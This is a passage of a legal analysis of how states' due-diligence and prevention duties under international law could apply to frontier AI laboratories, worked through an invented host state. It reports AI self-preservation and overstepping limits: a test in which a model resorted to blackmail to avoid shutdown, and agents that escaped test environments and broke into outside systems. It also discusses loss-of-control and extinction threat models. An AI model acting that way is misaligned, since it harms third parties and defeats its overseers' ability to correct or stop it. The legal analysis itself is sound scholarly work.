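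Without some filter, any imaginable disaster would trigger the duty. A court could reasonably ask whether the harm has a known mechanism, whether anyone has observed parts of it, and whether qualified people take it seriously. A damaging break-in by an escaped agent would easily pass this test because agents have already broken into real systems. Loss of control over a more capable system would probably pass too. Anthropic has reported, for example, that in a test its Claude Opus 4 model resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Extinction is a harder case because it requires several further steps that nobody has observed.

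A host government can act without resolving the argument about extinction, since many precautions would reduce both the proven dangers and the disputed ones. The disagreement matters more for how much the government must do. Harms that have already happened could justify mandatory testing and secure test environments, but a duty to halt training altogether would probably need much better evidence of the extinction risk.

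### Can a state foresee what an unpredictable system will do?

Partnership on AI says that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow companies to develop AI agents. But it concedes that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, and that an agent's actions may be unpredictable. Sayapin (2026), in *International Law for a Fragile World*, argues more broadly that AI changes the conditions under which harm occurs and under which lawyers can assign responsibility for it.

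Coco and Dias reply that governments already know AI is unpredictable, which puts them on notice of the risks. Druzin and colleagues add that people who build a system knowing they can't predict its effects should bear more responsibility as a result.

This reply works if the state could foresee the general kind of harm. A government that knows agents with internet access sometimes break into computers doesn't have to predict which computer will be next. The reply fails if no informed observer had thought of the kind of harm that occurred. Until the incidents of 2026 became public, a government could say with some plausibility that it had not expected a company's agents to attack outsiders during a test, but it can no longer say so.

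### The benefits of AI and the fear of forbidding everything

The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, argues that the benefits of AI are certain while the existential danger is speculative, so regulators should wait until they know more. Cass Sunstein argued more generally in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything, because both action and inaction carry risks. Regulation that delays a model capable of finding new medicines could also lead to deaths that the medicines would have prevented, and UNESCO has encouraged governments to use AI to protect the right to life.

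Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein himself makes an exception for possible catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. For these he accepts a large margin of safety and asks only that regulators choose the cheapest way to achieve it. The Rio Declaration likewise calls for "cost-effective" measures. This reply answers Sunstein's objection fairly well. It also partly answers McGinnis's, because waiting for more knowledge is sensible only if a mistake can be corrected later.

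But Druzin and colleagues then propose that governments should not authorise AI products until their possible adverse effects, including any existential threat, are fully understood, and that developers should bear the burden of proof. This would invite Sunstein's objection again, since no developer could prove that the possible adverse effects of a very capable model are fully understood. They admit that shifting the burden this way lacks sufficient international support, and the ICJ held in Pulp Mills that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof.

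The ordinary standard of due diligence better answers the fear that the duty would forbid everything, because it requires reasonable measures rather than proof of safety. The Commission's 2001 articles also list an activity's social, economic and technical advantages among the factors states should weigh when they negotiate precautions. A host government could therefore cite the prospect of new medicines to defend allowing a training run, but that would be a weak justification for never inspecting the laboratory.

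### Are the scholars reporting the law or making it?

Kenny accused scholars of creating the duty of due diligence in cyberspace that they claimed to find, and the charge is stronger for AI because governments have said less about it. Druzin and colleagues write that they want to "establish a legal basis" for an international response, and Druzin has signed a public statement on AI's extinction risk. They are openly trying to change what governments do, though this doesn't make their argument wrong. The government statements they quote on extinction are political warnings, such as a British deputy prime minister's remark that reducing the risk should be a global priority.

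Sulyok writes that the future of geoengineering depends partly on what international lawyers "think and project towards the wider public" about the prevention duty. That prediction may be right, but a customary rule requires the practice and legal beliefs of states, and lawyers can't create either by repeating one another's views.

Other writers claim less. Luo (2026) proposes that governments carry out their due diligence obligations through rules for cloud computing providers, but adds "where applicable". Maroz (2026) considers a treaty on AI and international security premature because the risks remain uncertain, and suggests principles of responsible behaviour instead. Chesterman and Türk have both called for new international red lines. People who want new rules evidently think the existing ones aren't clear enough, though they may still think some apply. According to UNIDIR, even the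 International Law Commission's first report on due diligence acknowledges that the legal character of due diligence is unclear.

Not all of this work is advocacy. Lawyers often apply general rules to new facts, as the ICJ did when it extended the prevention duty to climate change. Scholars who say that the duty begins before any harm occurs are reporting what the Court has said. Those who say that precaution binds states on every subject, or that a government must protect the lives of everyone its companies might endanger, are proposing law that few states have accepted. The claim that the prevention duty covers harm done through software is more defensible, because it follows from a principle that the ICJ has applied outside environmental law. But apart from Costa Rica, and perhaps Norway, hardly any government has said it agrees.

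## What the duty would require of a state that hosts powerful AI development

If the prevention duty covers AI, a state that hosts a frontier laboratory would have to act before other states complain. It would have to license the most dangerous projects, check the developer's account of the risk, warn other governments, and monitor a model for as long as copies of it exist. It would rarely have to stop a training run permanently, but it might have to delay one.

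The fullest list of steps is in the International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on prevention. For environmental harm, the ICJ has confirmed several of them as custom, including risk assessment, notification and consultation, in the San Juan River cases and the climate opinion. Others, such as a wait of up to six months for foreign governments to reply, have little support outside the draft articles, so a host state could accept the duty and still dispute them.

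### What raises or lowers the standard of care

The International Law Commission wrote that a state's care must be proportional to the risk in each case. It expected much stricter policies and more vigorous enforcement for "ultrahazardous" activities, where an accident is unlikely but would be grave. An operation's size, location and materials all affect how much care is required. For an AI model, the nearest equivalents are probably the computing power behind it, the abilities found in tests, and whether it can access the internet. The same data centre might produce a model that recommends recipes and one that can hack into a power company, and the state would owe much more care over the second.

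The duty also depends on whether the state knew, or should have known, that the activity carried a risk of significant harm. In 1989 the Commission's rapporteur, Julio Barbosa, proposed to hold a state accountable if it "knew or had means of knowing" of the risk, according to Pemmaraju. That phrase was dropped, but the final commentary sets much the same standard, because it expects a state to make reasonable efforts to inform itself. A government that could demand a laboratory's test results has the means of knowing, even if it never asks for them.

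A state's lack of legal power over the source of a danger is a poor excuse for failing to prevent harm. During the American Civil War, British shipyards built warships, including the *Alabama*, that the Confederacy used against American shipping. In the arbitration that followed, Britain argued that it owed only "such care as Governments ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns", while the United States wanted diligence in proportion to what was at stake. The tribunal seems to have preferred the American view, and it criticised Britain for overlooking a neutral state's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient. By the same reasoning, a government that has given its officials no authority over AI laboratories can't use that as a defence. This is awkward for the United States, which won the argument and is now a main host of those laboratories.

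What the duty requires depends partly on a state's practical control. A government can send inspectors to a data centre on its territory but can do little about a copy of the model running abroad. Capacity matters too, since the Commission measured states against what it called a "good Government" and expected more from rich ones. The standard also changes as technology and science develop, so precautions that were reasonable for the models of 2023 could be careless for those of 2026.

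### An invented case

Veldia is a wealthy country that has joined no AI treaty. Two frontier laboratories, Alder and Birch, train their models there. Tests on a smaller version of Alder's planned next model suggest that the full model may be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human direction. Alder reports this to the industry ministry in writing. Birch is working on something similar but has told the ministry nothing.

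Alder's letter gives Veldia actual knowledge of a risk. The ministry doesn't yet know whether the model will have the ability, but the prevention duty doesn't require certainty. The letter also affects what Veldia should know about Birch. Once one leading laboratory thinks such a model is within reach, the obvious next step is to ask the other, and if the ministry didn't ask, Birch's silence would be a weak excuse for not knowing.

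### A developer's declaration as evidence of knowledge

OpenAI published something close to Alder's letter in August 2026. On 7 August, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities. This is the highest risk level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold.

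On 1 September OpenAI placed Astra at a capability level it had never assigned to a model before. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), a suitably equipped Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

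If the prevention duty covers AI, the US government probably had to start asking questions on 7 August. "Cannot rule out" expresses ignorance as much as warning, but when the possible harm is severe, that is reason enough to find out more. After 1 September the government could hardly have denied knowing about the capability. By 4 September ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, was telling organisations to prepare for AI-driven attacks (*Preparing for Impact*, 2026), and a host government can't plausibly claim to know less about a company on its own territory than a foreign agency that has read the company's announcement.

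A developer's declaration is not conclusive. OpenAI defined the critical level for its own purposes, while the legal test is what a properly informed observer would conclude. A company might exaggerate a danger for publicity or play one down to avoid regulation. The danger also depends on a model's safeguards, not only its capabilities. A government may therefore reject a developer's claim after checking it, but may not ignore it.

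A declaration is much weaker evidence of knowledge under the Corfu Channel duty, because that duty concerns acts against other states' rights. A government can know that a model could be used to attack a foreign bank without knowing that anyone is using it that way.

If companies' declarations count as evidence against the host state, its government may prefer that companies not make them. The "should have known" test reduces this incentive, because a government remains answerable for what reasonable questions would have revealed. Some incentive remains, because a foreign state would find it much harder to prove its case without the developer's own statements.

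### The seven steps

No court has applied the articles to AI, so the three levels in this table are estimates. A state at the minimal level would follow the form of each article but would probably still breach the duty if the model were as dangerous as Alder's. The adequate level is what ordinary due diligence would most likely require. The stringent level is closer to what the ICJ expects of states on climate change, and Veldia would have to meet it only if the evidence of danger were strong.

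| Step | Minimal | Adequate | Stringent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation (article 6) | Laboratories register their projects and receive standard approval | A licence before training and another before any major change | Separate licences for training, internal use and release, which lapse if tests find a new danger |
| Risk assessment (article 7) | The laboratory writes it and an official reads it | A public authority checks the laboratory's evidence and considers harm abroad | Independent experts run their own tests and consider the option of not building the model |
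| Notification (article 8) | A public notice describes the risk in general terms | Every government receives a direct notice and a summary of the assessment | Governments also receive confidential briefings and time to reply before Veldia decides |
| Consultation (articles 9 and 10) | Veldia answers written questions | Veldia holds talks with governments that ask and gives reasons for its decision | Veldia agrees on precautions with them and suspends risky work during the talks |
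| Continued monitoring (articles 5 and 12) | The laboratory sends a yearly report | Inspectors can see test results and logs, and Veldia shares relevant findings | Inspectors work on site, and oversight continues after the model's retirement |
| Emergency plans (article 16) | The laboratory has a written shutdown plan | Veldia rehearses the plan and keeps a contact point open day and night | Veldia holds joint exercises with other governments |
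| Urgent warning (article 17) | Veldia warns the governments of known victims as soon as it learns of an attack | Veldia warns every government at risk and makes laboratories report to it at once | Automatic alarms reach Veldia and foreign cyber agencies together |

### Authorisation

Article 6 requires the state's permission before a dangerous activity begins or undergoes a major change, and before a change that would make a harmless activity dangerous. Alder therefore needs a licence before it starts training. Birch needs one too, because the requirement also covers projects already under way. The International Law Commission let the state decide whether an existing project may continue while the operator applies, but assumed that the state would stop the project if it refused permission.

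The comparison with a factory on a river is imperfect because a factory mostly stays as its builders designed it, whereas a developer may alter a model every few weeks. Connecting an existing model to the internet can also be riskier than training a larger one. If Veldia required a new licence for every update, its officials would soon be approving applications without reading them. It would do better to require one only for major changes, defined as those that give a model new capabilities or access to new systems.

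Withdrawing permission also works less well for AI than for a factory. Closing a factory stops its discharge into the river. Training a model produces a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. If Alder publishes the weights or someone steals them, cancelling Alder's licence won't recover the copies. Veldia therefore has to set the security conditions before training produces weights worth stealing.

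### Risk assessment

Under article 7, Veldia must base its decision on an assessment of the harm the model could do in other countries, including harm to people and property. Alder may write the assessment, but the Commission presumed that the state would designate an authority to evaluate it and accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. Veldia therefore could not blame Alder for a poor assessment that its own authority had endorsed.

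The Commission left the detailed content of the assessment to national law. It cited a fuller model, a treaty on environmental impact assessment across borders, which lists nine items. These include reasonable alternatives to the project, the option of doing nothing, the methods of prediction, and gaps in knowledge. The requirement to report gaps in knowledge would be especially useful for AI, because a laboratory would have to admit which abilities its tests can't measure. Coco and Dias propose that an impartial body of experts assess AI systems from conception to deployment, including their training data and how they behave in unexpected conditions.

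An engineer can estimate much of a mill's discharge from the plans, but nobody can reliably assess a frontier model this way, because some of its abilities become clear only after training and testing. Alder's first assessment would therefore be largely a forecast based on smaller models. Veldia would need further assessments at fixed points during training, before Alder's staff start to use the model, and before its release.

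The tests themselves can also be dangerous. Testing whether a model can attack networks requires letting it try, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment. Veldia would therefore have to approve the test arrangements as well as the results. Assessing a planned factory carries little risk of polluting the river, because the factory hasn't been built yet.

### Notification when every country is at risk

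If the assessment finds a risk of significant harm, article 8 requires Veldia to notify the states at risk and send them the assessment, along with the available technical information behind it, including both the raw data and Veldia's analysis. For river pollution, the states at risk are those downstream. But a model that can break into well-defended networks endangers every country that has networks, so Veldia would have to notify almost every government in the world.

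In its commentary on article 12, the International Law Commission suggested that states could exchange information through a competent international organisation when the information may affect many of them. No organisation clearly has this job for AI. Veldia could still circulate a notice through the UN, so the lack of a specialised body would be a weak excuse for not notifying other states.

Article 8 also forbids the host state to decide on authorisation for up to six months while it waits for replies. That is a long time in AI development. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model. A host government would probably object that its companies could lose their lead during such a wait. The ICJ's statements of the duty also contain no six-month rule. A shorter period might satisfy due diligence if it gave foreign cyber agencies enough time to study the risk and prepare.

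A warning about AI can also help an attacker. A detailed report on how Alder's model defeats a common security system could serve as a manual, whereas telling a downstream country about mercury in the water doesn't make the mercury more dangerous. A warning may reveal commercial secrets too, and perhaps military secrets if the armed forces are a customer.

Article 14 lets a state withhold information vital to its national security, or information that concerns industrial secrets or intellectual property. The Commission called this a narrow exception. The host state must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as it can, such as a general description of the risk and the type and extent of possible harm. Veldia could withhold the model's weights, Alder's training methods and the details of unrepaired flaws. It could not conceal that the model might attack networks unaided.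 OpenAI publicly described that ability in Astra, so Veldia would struggle to argue that a general warning would necessarily reveal secrets.

Under Article 13, states should also inform members of the public at risk, including those abroad, and find out their views. For a factory, this might mean a hearing in the next town. Veldia could publish a summary and invite comments from hospitals, banks and security researchers in other countries, since it couldn't consult everyone who uses a computer.

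If Veldia notifies nobody, another state can start the process under article 11. That state must document reasonable grounds for believing that it is at risk, and a "vague and unsubstantiated apprehension" is not enough. A country downstream of a factory can test the water, but a country worried about Alder's model would have nothing similar to test before an attack. Its best evidence may be a developer's public declaration. If Veldia still believes that it doesn't have to notify, it must give documented reasons, and it must consult the other state if those reasons don't satisfy that state.

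### Consultation without a veto

Any state concerned can ask for consultations under article 9. The participants must agree at the start on a reasonable time frame, and they must negotiate in good faith. For the good-faith requirement, the Commission relied on the Lake Lanoux award, a 1957 decision in a dispute over French plans to divert water that flowed into Spain. The tribunal held that consultations must be genuine and not "mere formalities". If Veldia had already promised Alder a licence, its talks with foreign governments would be hard to describe as genuine.

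If the talks fail, Veldia may let the project go ahead without the other states' consent, but it must still take their interests into account. Article 10 lists factors for finding a fair balance, including the degree of risk, the means of reducing it, the benefits of the activity, and whether safer alternatives exist. The parties must also consider the standards that the complaining state applies to its own comparable activities. A country that lets its own laboratories train similar models without supervision would therefore have a weaker complaint than one that regulates them strictly.

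The usual precaution for a factory is to reduce the discharge at its source, but with a model like Alder's, much of the protection may have to happen in the countries at risk. Before releasing the model, Alder could use it to find flaws in widely used software and give the software's makers time to fix them. Veldia could offer foreign cyber agencies supervised access for the same purpose. But even with a good warning, a poor country may be unable to update its hospitals' computers in time. Under article 10, the states can discuss who contributes to the cost of prevention. The Commission's starting point was that the operator or the host state pays, so Veldia shouldn't expect the poor country to pay to protect itself from Alder's model.

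### Monitoring, emergency plans and urgent warning

Due diligence continues after the state grants a licence. Article 5 requires suitable monitoring, which the Commission linked to the inspections states generally carry out for hazardous activities. Article 12 requires Veldia and the states at risk to exchange relevant information while the activity continues. The exchange goes both ways, so a foreign agency that noticed a new kind of attack and suspected that Alder's model was involved should tell Veldia.

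The exchange of information may have to continue after the activity ends. The International Law Commission gave the example of nuclear waste, which remains dangerous after a plant closes. Model weights are similar, because somebody still has to guard or delete them if Alder withdraws the model from sale. Unlike nuclear waste, though, weights are easy to copy, and Veldia may never find out how many copies exist.

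Article 16 requires contingency plans, made in cooperation with other states where appropriate. The Commission's suggestions include early warning systems, equipment maintenance and staff training. For AI, Coco and Dias suggest mechanisms that shut a system down after a set time or when an important safety feature deteriorates, and ways for human operators to take control. These help while the model is still on Alder's computers, but once it has copied itself to servers in other countries, the plan depends on cooperation with those countries' governments. Veldia would need to know beforehand whom to call in each country and what technical evidence would help officials there find the copies.

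In an emergency, article 17 requires the host state to notify states at risk "without delay" and by the fastest means available. The Commission explained "without delay" as immediately upon learning of the emergency. The 1986 treaty on nuclear accidents requires notifying states to give the time, place and nature of the accident, its known or assumed cause, how it may develop, and the protective measures taken outside the site. A first warning about an AI attack could follow this list even while investigators were still working out what had happened.

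Article 17 binds the state but doesn't specify when a company must inform the state. In the Medicare case, OpenAI informed Australia 84 days after the intrusion. If Veldia let its laboratories report that slowly, it could warn other governments as soon as it knew, but the warning would come too late to be useful. The table therefore includes a domestic reporting rule as part of adequate compliance, because without one a state can't make the reasonable effort to inform itself that due diligence requires.

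### Could Veldia leave the work to the laboratories?

Companies can take serious precautions without a legal order. OpenAI identified Astra's capability under its own policy and strengthened the safeguards. It also warned customers that the safeguards could mistakenly slow or stop legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A state that wants to rely on voluntary policies can cite this as evidence that they work. It can add that article 6 lets the state choose the form of authorisation, and that the Commission did not expect governments to run private projects themselves.

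But the Commission did expect governments to make rules for private operators and apply them. The ICJ similarly required states to adopt suitable rules and enforce them in Pulp Mills. Under a purely voluntary system, the laboratory sets the danger threshold, decides whether its model has crossed it, and judges its own safeguards. It can also change its policy when a competitor gets ahead, and Birch may not have a policy.

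Veldia could still use company policies. It could review Alder's policy, write its main promises into the licence, require Birch to meet the same standard, and keep the power to intervene. Those promises would then be part of a public system of control. Occasional review might be enough for a model with only modest risks, but unenforceable promises would almost certainly not be enough for one that may be able to carry out serious cyberattacks unaided.

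### Would a poorer state owe less?

Suppose instead that Veldia is poor and has no experts of its own, and Alder is a foreign company that built a data centre there for the cheap electricity. The International Law Commission accepted that a state with limited resources owes less care than a rich one, but it expected every government to be vigilant and monitor hazardous activities. The climate treaties also adjust what states owe. The climate opinion, as quoted by ASIL, refers to parties' "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities" under the Paris Agreement.

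Even if Veldia were poor, it would have to know that the project existed, obtain a credible assessment, and warn other countries, though it wouldn't have to set up its own institute to test frontier models. Under Article 4, states are to seek help from international organisations where necessary, and the Commission expected operators to bear the costs of prevention. Veldia can make Alder, which can afford thousands of advanced chips, pay for outside inspectors as a condition of its licence.

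After Bhopal, developing countries raised the worry that they would have to answer for multinationals they can't control. That worry is fair, particularly if Alder's engineers work abroad and refuse to share information. The company's home state may then have duties of its own. But refusing a licence requires much less expertise than supervising a dangerous model. A government that knows it can't supervise one, and can't get help, would struggle to defend approving it. That would be hard on a country that needs the investment, though article 10 lets it weigh the project's economic benefits.

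### Could the duty require Veldia to stop a training run?

According to Pemmaraju, a main aim of the Commission's 1996 draft was to help states continue activities that mostly benefit society despite their adverse effects, not to prohibit them. Coco and Dias also reject the idea that due diligence should stall progress in AI, but they would have states consider a moratorium on fully automated weapons.

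Read together, articles 3 and 9 seem to require a state to take all appropriate precautions, and to forbid an activity only when no appropriate precaution would be enough. Somebody who wants a ban could argue that article 3 demands more, because it puts prevention first and lets a state settle for minimising the risk only if it can't fully prevent the harm. Veldia can always prevent harm from a model by forbidding Alder to build it, so article 3 would require a ban. But on that reading the host state could never let the activity go ahead after failed consultations, which article 9 expressly allows.

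A temporary halt has firmer support. If Alder breaks the conditions of its licence, article 6 requires appropriate action, including terminating the licence where necessary. If another state has requested consultations because Veldia gave no notice, article 11 requires Veldia, if that state asks, to arrange feasible precautions and, where appropriate, to suspend the activity for a reasonable period. Veldia might also have to pause the run on its own initiative if the laboratory had lost control of its test environment or couldn't protect the weights from theft. In each case, Alder could resume once it had fixed the problem.

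Veldia would usually have good reason to restrict a model's use before it restricted training. Training on isolated, well-guarded computers may expose other countries to little immediate danger, so Veldia could let the run continue but forbid Alder to connect the model to the internet or sell access. This argument is less convincing if developers give models tools and network access during training, because a rule that covered only release would then come too late. OpenAI acknowledged in its August statement on pacing development that developing and testing more capable models internally carries risks.

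Veldia's strongest objection to a long halt would be that a less careful country might build the model first. Article 10 does not mention competition between states, but its list of factors is open, so Veldia could raise the point in consultations. This would be a better reason to keep the pause short and ask other host states to pause too than to continue a run that Veldia knew it couldn't make safe. If a substantial chance of a disaster abroad remained even with all the available safeguards, the only appropriate measure left would be to refuse permission.

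## Legal consequences of a breach and lawful responses by other states

A state that breaches the Corfu Channel duty or the prevention duty must end the breach and repair the harm it caused. A state injured by AI would struggle to get compensation, because it must show that proper care would have averted the harm. It can also rarely take the other state to court without that state's consent. It can more easily use protest, trade restrictions and countermeasures. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful acts that an injured state may take, within limits, to make a wrongdoing state comply. None of these responses permits military force, which is a serious problem for the proposed treaties against superintelligence, because they would let members attack facilities in states that never joined.

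The main rules are in the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which are separate from its 2001 articles on prevention. States have never turned the responsibility articles into a treaty, but the ICJ treats many of them as customary law. They set out the consequences of breaching a duty but don't define the duty itself, as the commentary explains (International Law Commission, 2001).

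### Proving a failure to prevent

A state commits a wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. To win compensation, the injured state must also show that the breach caused it damage.

Suppose Veldia, the invented host state, licenses Alder's model without checking the laboratory's tests. During an internal trial, one of Alder's AI agents escapes and shuts down hospital computers in another country, Corvia. Corvia must first show that Veldia owed it a duty. If a court limited the prevention duty to environmental harm, Corvia would have to rely on the Corfu Channel duty, and it would probably lose unless Veldia knew about the attack in time to act.

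Corvia must then show that Veldia took too little care. In 1980 the ICJ held Iran responsible for failing to protect the American embassy in Tehran. It found that the Iranian authorities knew their obligations, knew that the embassy needed urgent help, and had the means to provide it. Alder's written warning to the ministry would help Corvia establish much the same about Veldia.

Veldia would hold most of the other documents. In Corfu Channel, the ICJ accepted circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the territory where the proof was located, but the inferences had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. Corvia would therefore need more than a suspicion that Veldia's inspectors were careless.

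The causal link is probably the hardest part. The ICJ requires "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury, and in the climate opinion it refused to presume one. When the wrongful act is a failure to prevent something, a court has to ask what would have happened if the state had done its duty. In its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, the ICJ found that Serbia had failed to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica but awarded no compensation, because it couldn't conclude with enough certainty that action by Serbia would have averted it.

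The same reasoning could defeat Corvia's claim. If Alder had left its test environment open to the internet and any competent inspector would have noticed, Corvia has a good claim. If the agent escaped through a software flaw that nobody knew about, Veldia can argue that even a perfect inspection would not have prevented the escape.

Corvia might do better by citing a 2022 judgment in which the ICJ ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million. The Court required Uganda to show that its own failures had not caused the injuries in Ituri, a district it had occupied. But an occupying army controls a district much more closely than a ministry controls a laboratory, so Corvia could use the case only as an analogy.

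Other causes of the damage wouldn't necessarily excuse Veldia. The ICJ has held that a state may owe reparation even when the damage had several causes, and it can divide responsibility among those who contributed to it. If Corvia's hospitals had ignored a warning to update their software, a court could reduce the award.

### Does a breach need actual harm?

Under article 14 of the articles on state responsibility, a state breaches an obligation to prevent a given event when the event occurs. Veldia could therefore argue that poor supervision is not a breach until it causes harm. The ICJ's climate opinion undermines that argument for the prevention duty, because the court listed failures to regulate and to carry out impact assessments as possible wrongful acts, and said that the duties to stop and not repeat a breach apply whether or not harm has occurred. Article 14 gives Veldia a stronger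 defence under the Corfu Channel duty.

A state that proves only a procedural breach may gain little from it. In Pulp Mills, Argentina asked the ICJ to order the mill dismantled, but the Court, by which time the mill was running, held that its finding of a procedural breach was sufficient satisfaction. A finding that Veldia had skipped an assessment would be far more useful if it came while Alder was still training the model.

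### What the wrongdoing state would owe

If the breach is continuing, Veldia must end it. The wrongful act is Veldia's neglect, not Alder's training run, so Veldia would normally have to inspect the laboratory and impose safeguards, but would not have to delete the model. The ICJ said in the climate opinion that a state may also have to revoke wrongful administrative measures, which could include a licence that Veldia granted without an assessment. Paying compensation would not end Veldia's original duty.

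Where circumstances require, Veldia must also offer assurances that it won't repeat the breach. It might promise to pass a law requiring laboratories to report escaped agents within hours.

Reparation must be full and can take three forms. Restitution restores the earlier situation, for example by rebuilding the hospitals' systems. Compensation covers loss that can be measured in money, such as the cost of repairs and emergency care. Satisfaction can be an apology or a court's declaration that the state acted unlawfully. If the exact loss is uncertain, a court may exceptionally award a global sum within the range the evidence supports. Awards can be much smaller than claims. Costa Rica asked Nicaragua for about $6.7 million after the San Juan River dispute, and the ICJ awarded about $379,000 in 2018.

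For the worst AI risks, reparation is close to useless, since a country that has lost much of its population gains little from a right to compensation. The duty to end a breach is much more valuable, provided that someone can invoke it before the disaster.

### Who can complain, and to which court

As the injured state, Corvia can invoke Veldia's responsibility. Other states could do so only if Veldia's obligation were owed to the international community as a whole (erga omnes). The ICJ has said that climate obligations are of this kind, but it is uncertain whether a court would find the same for AI.

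A state that has the right to complain may still have no court that can hear its claim. In a 1995 case about East Timor, the ICJ accepted that self-determination is an obligation erga omnes but treated this as separate from whether a state has consented to the Court's jurisdiction. It declined to decide Portugal's claim against Australia because that would have required judging the conduct of Indonesia, which had not consented.

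States can consent to the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance, in a treaty, or for a single dispute. Albania accepted the Court's jurisdiction over Corfu Channel in a letter. In Pulp Mills, jurisdiction came from a clause in the river treaty, so the Court could rule only on breaches of that treaty. About 75 states accept the Court's jurisdiction more generally, often with reservations. The United States withdrew its acceptance in the 1980s after the Court agreed to hear Nicaragua's case against it, and China has no acceptance in force. A customary claim about AI against either country would therefore almost certainly need that country's agreement.

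If the ICJ had jurisdiction, a threatened state could ask for provisional measures, which are binding orders that protect its rights until judgment. The state would have to show a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to rights it plausibly holds. This is the most likely way for a court to pause a training run, but it would be hard to prove that an unfinished model poses an imminent risk.

Winning a case doesn't guarantee payment. In December 1949 the ICJ ordered Albania to pay Britain £843,947 for the damage in the Corfu Channel. Albania refused, and the two governments didn't settle until 1992.

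### What an advisory opinion on AI could do

The UN General Assembly can ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on any legal question, and neither the United States nor China could veto the request. The Court could say whether the duty to prevent cross-border harm extends beyond the environment, which is the biggest uncertainty in the argument. It could also explain when a host state must assess an AI project and warn other countries.

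The proceedings might be as useful as the answer, because participating governments would have to say in writing whether existing law covers AI. Their statements would be the kind of opinio juris that is now missing.

An opinion could not bind Veldia or order it to compensate Corvia. The ICJ would probably also avoid deciding whether any particular state was in breach, as it did on climate change. It took more than two years to answer the climate request, and frontier models could change a great deal in that time. The Court might also confine the duty to environmental harm, and host states could then quote its opinion against any later claim.

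### Sanctions and countermeasures

Many sanctions are unfriendly but lawful, so they need no special justification. Lawyers call them retorsion. Corvia may protest, expel Veldia's diplomats, refuse visas or stop selling Veldia chips, unless it has promised not to. In 1986 the ICJ held that an American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not breach the customary rule against intervention, although it did breach a treaty of friendship between the two countries.

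WTO agreements are the most likely obstacle today, since they restrict export bans and discrimination between members, but they contain exceptions for essential security interests. A WTO panel held in 2019 that it could review a state's use of such an exception, while the United States insists that each state decides for itself whether one applies.

If a sanction would break an obligation to Veldia, Corvia can try to justify it as a countermeasure. The articles on state responsibility set these conditions:

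- Veldia must actually have committed a wrongful act. A sincere mistake by Corvia is no defence, and Corvia would then be the wrongdoer.
- Corvia must aim to make Veldia comply, not to punish it.
- Corvia must first ask Veldia to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights.
- The measure must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and must end when Veldia complies.
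- Corvia may not use force or violate fundamental human rights.

A court would closely examine whether Corvia's countermeasures were proportionate. After Hungary abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river's water on a shared stretch. The ICJ held in 1997 that the diversion was disproportionate and therefore not a lawful countermeasure. Corvia might be justified in suspending an agreement that gave Veldia's cloud companies access to its market. If Veldia had failed to act, Corvia might also be justified in remotely and temporarily freezing the servers that ran the escaped agent, but it could not shut down Veldia's hospitals in return.

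It is unclear whether Corvia's allies could take countermeasures too. Article 54 leaves the question open by referring only to "lawful measures", and the International Law Commission thought in 2001 that practice was too limited to show a clear right. Supporters of such a right can point to the suspension of Polish and Yugoslav airlines' landing rights in the 1980s and 1990s, and to the freezing of Russian central bank assets since 2022. For cyber operations, Estonia has supported collective countermeasures, France has rejected them, and Canada has found too little practice to permit them. For AI, the allies would also have to show that Veldia owed its duty to them, so Corvia has a much stronger legal basis for acting alone.

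### Necessity without a wrongdoer

Corvia could plead necessity even if Veldia had not breached any duty, for example if an agent escaped despite reasonable supervision. It would have to show that breaking its own obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril", and that doing so did not seriously impair an essential interest of Veldia or of the international community. Corvia could not rely on necessity if it had contributed to the situation.

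In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that had run aground off Cornwall, to burn its leaking oil. The ship lay outside British territorial waters, and nobody protested. Lawyers often cite the case as an example of necessity. An AI equivalent might be a state disabling copies of an AI agent that run in another country and are attacking its hospitals, when the host government can't respond in time.

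Necessity would be much harder to plead against a training run. Hungary pleaded it in the Danube case, citing danger to its water supply. The ICJ accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but held that the "mere apprehension" of a possible peril is not enough. People who believe that superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone can argue that the danger meets this test, but they would have to persuade judges of that certainty despite disagreement among experts.

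### The ban on force

The UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. The two main exceptions are authorization by the Security Council and self-defence against an armed attack. Neither countermeasures nor necessity can justify breaking the core of this ban.

Some governments accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. However, training a model is not normally an attack, even if the result might be catastrophic, because the host state is not directing violence at anyone. The closest precedent also weighs against early strikes. Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid.

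### What the superintelligence drafts would permit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction, drafted two treaties in 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025) appears on the website of a book about the same danger. Its drafters say they are not well-versed in international law.

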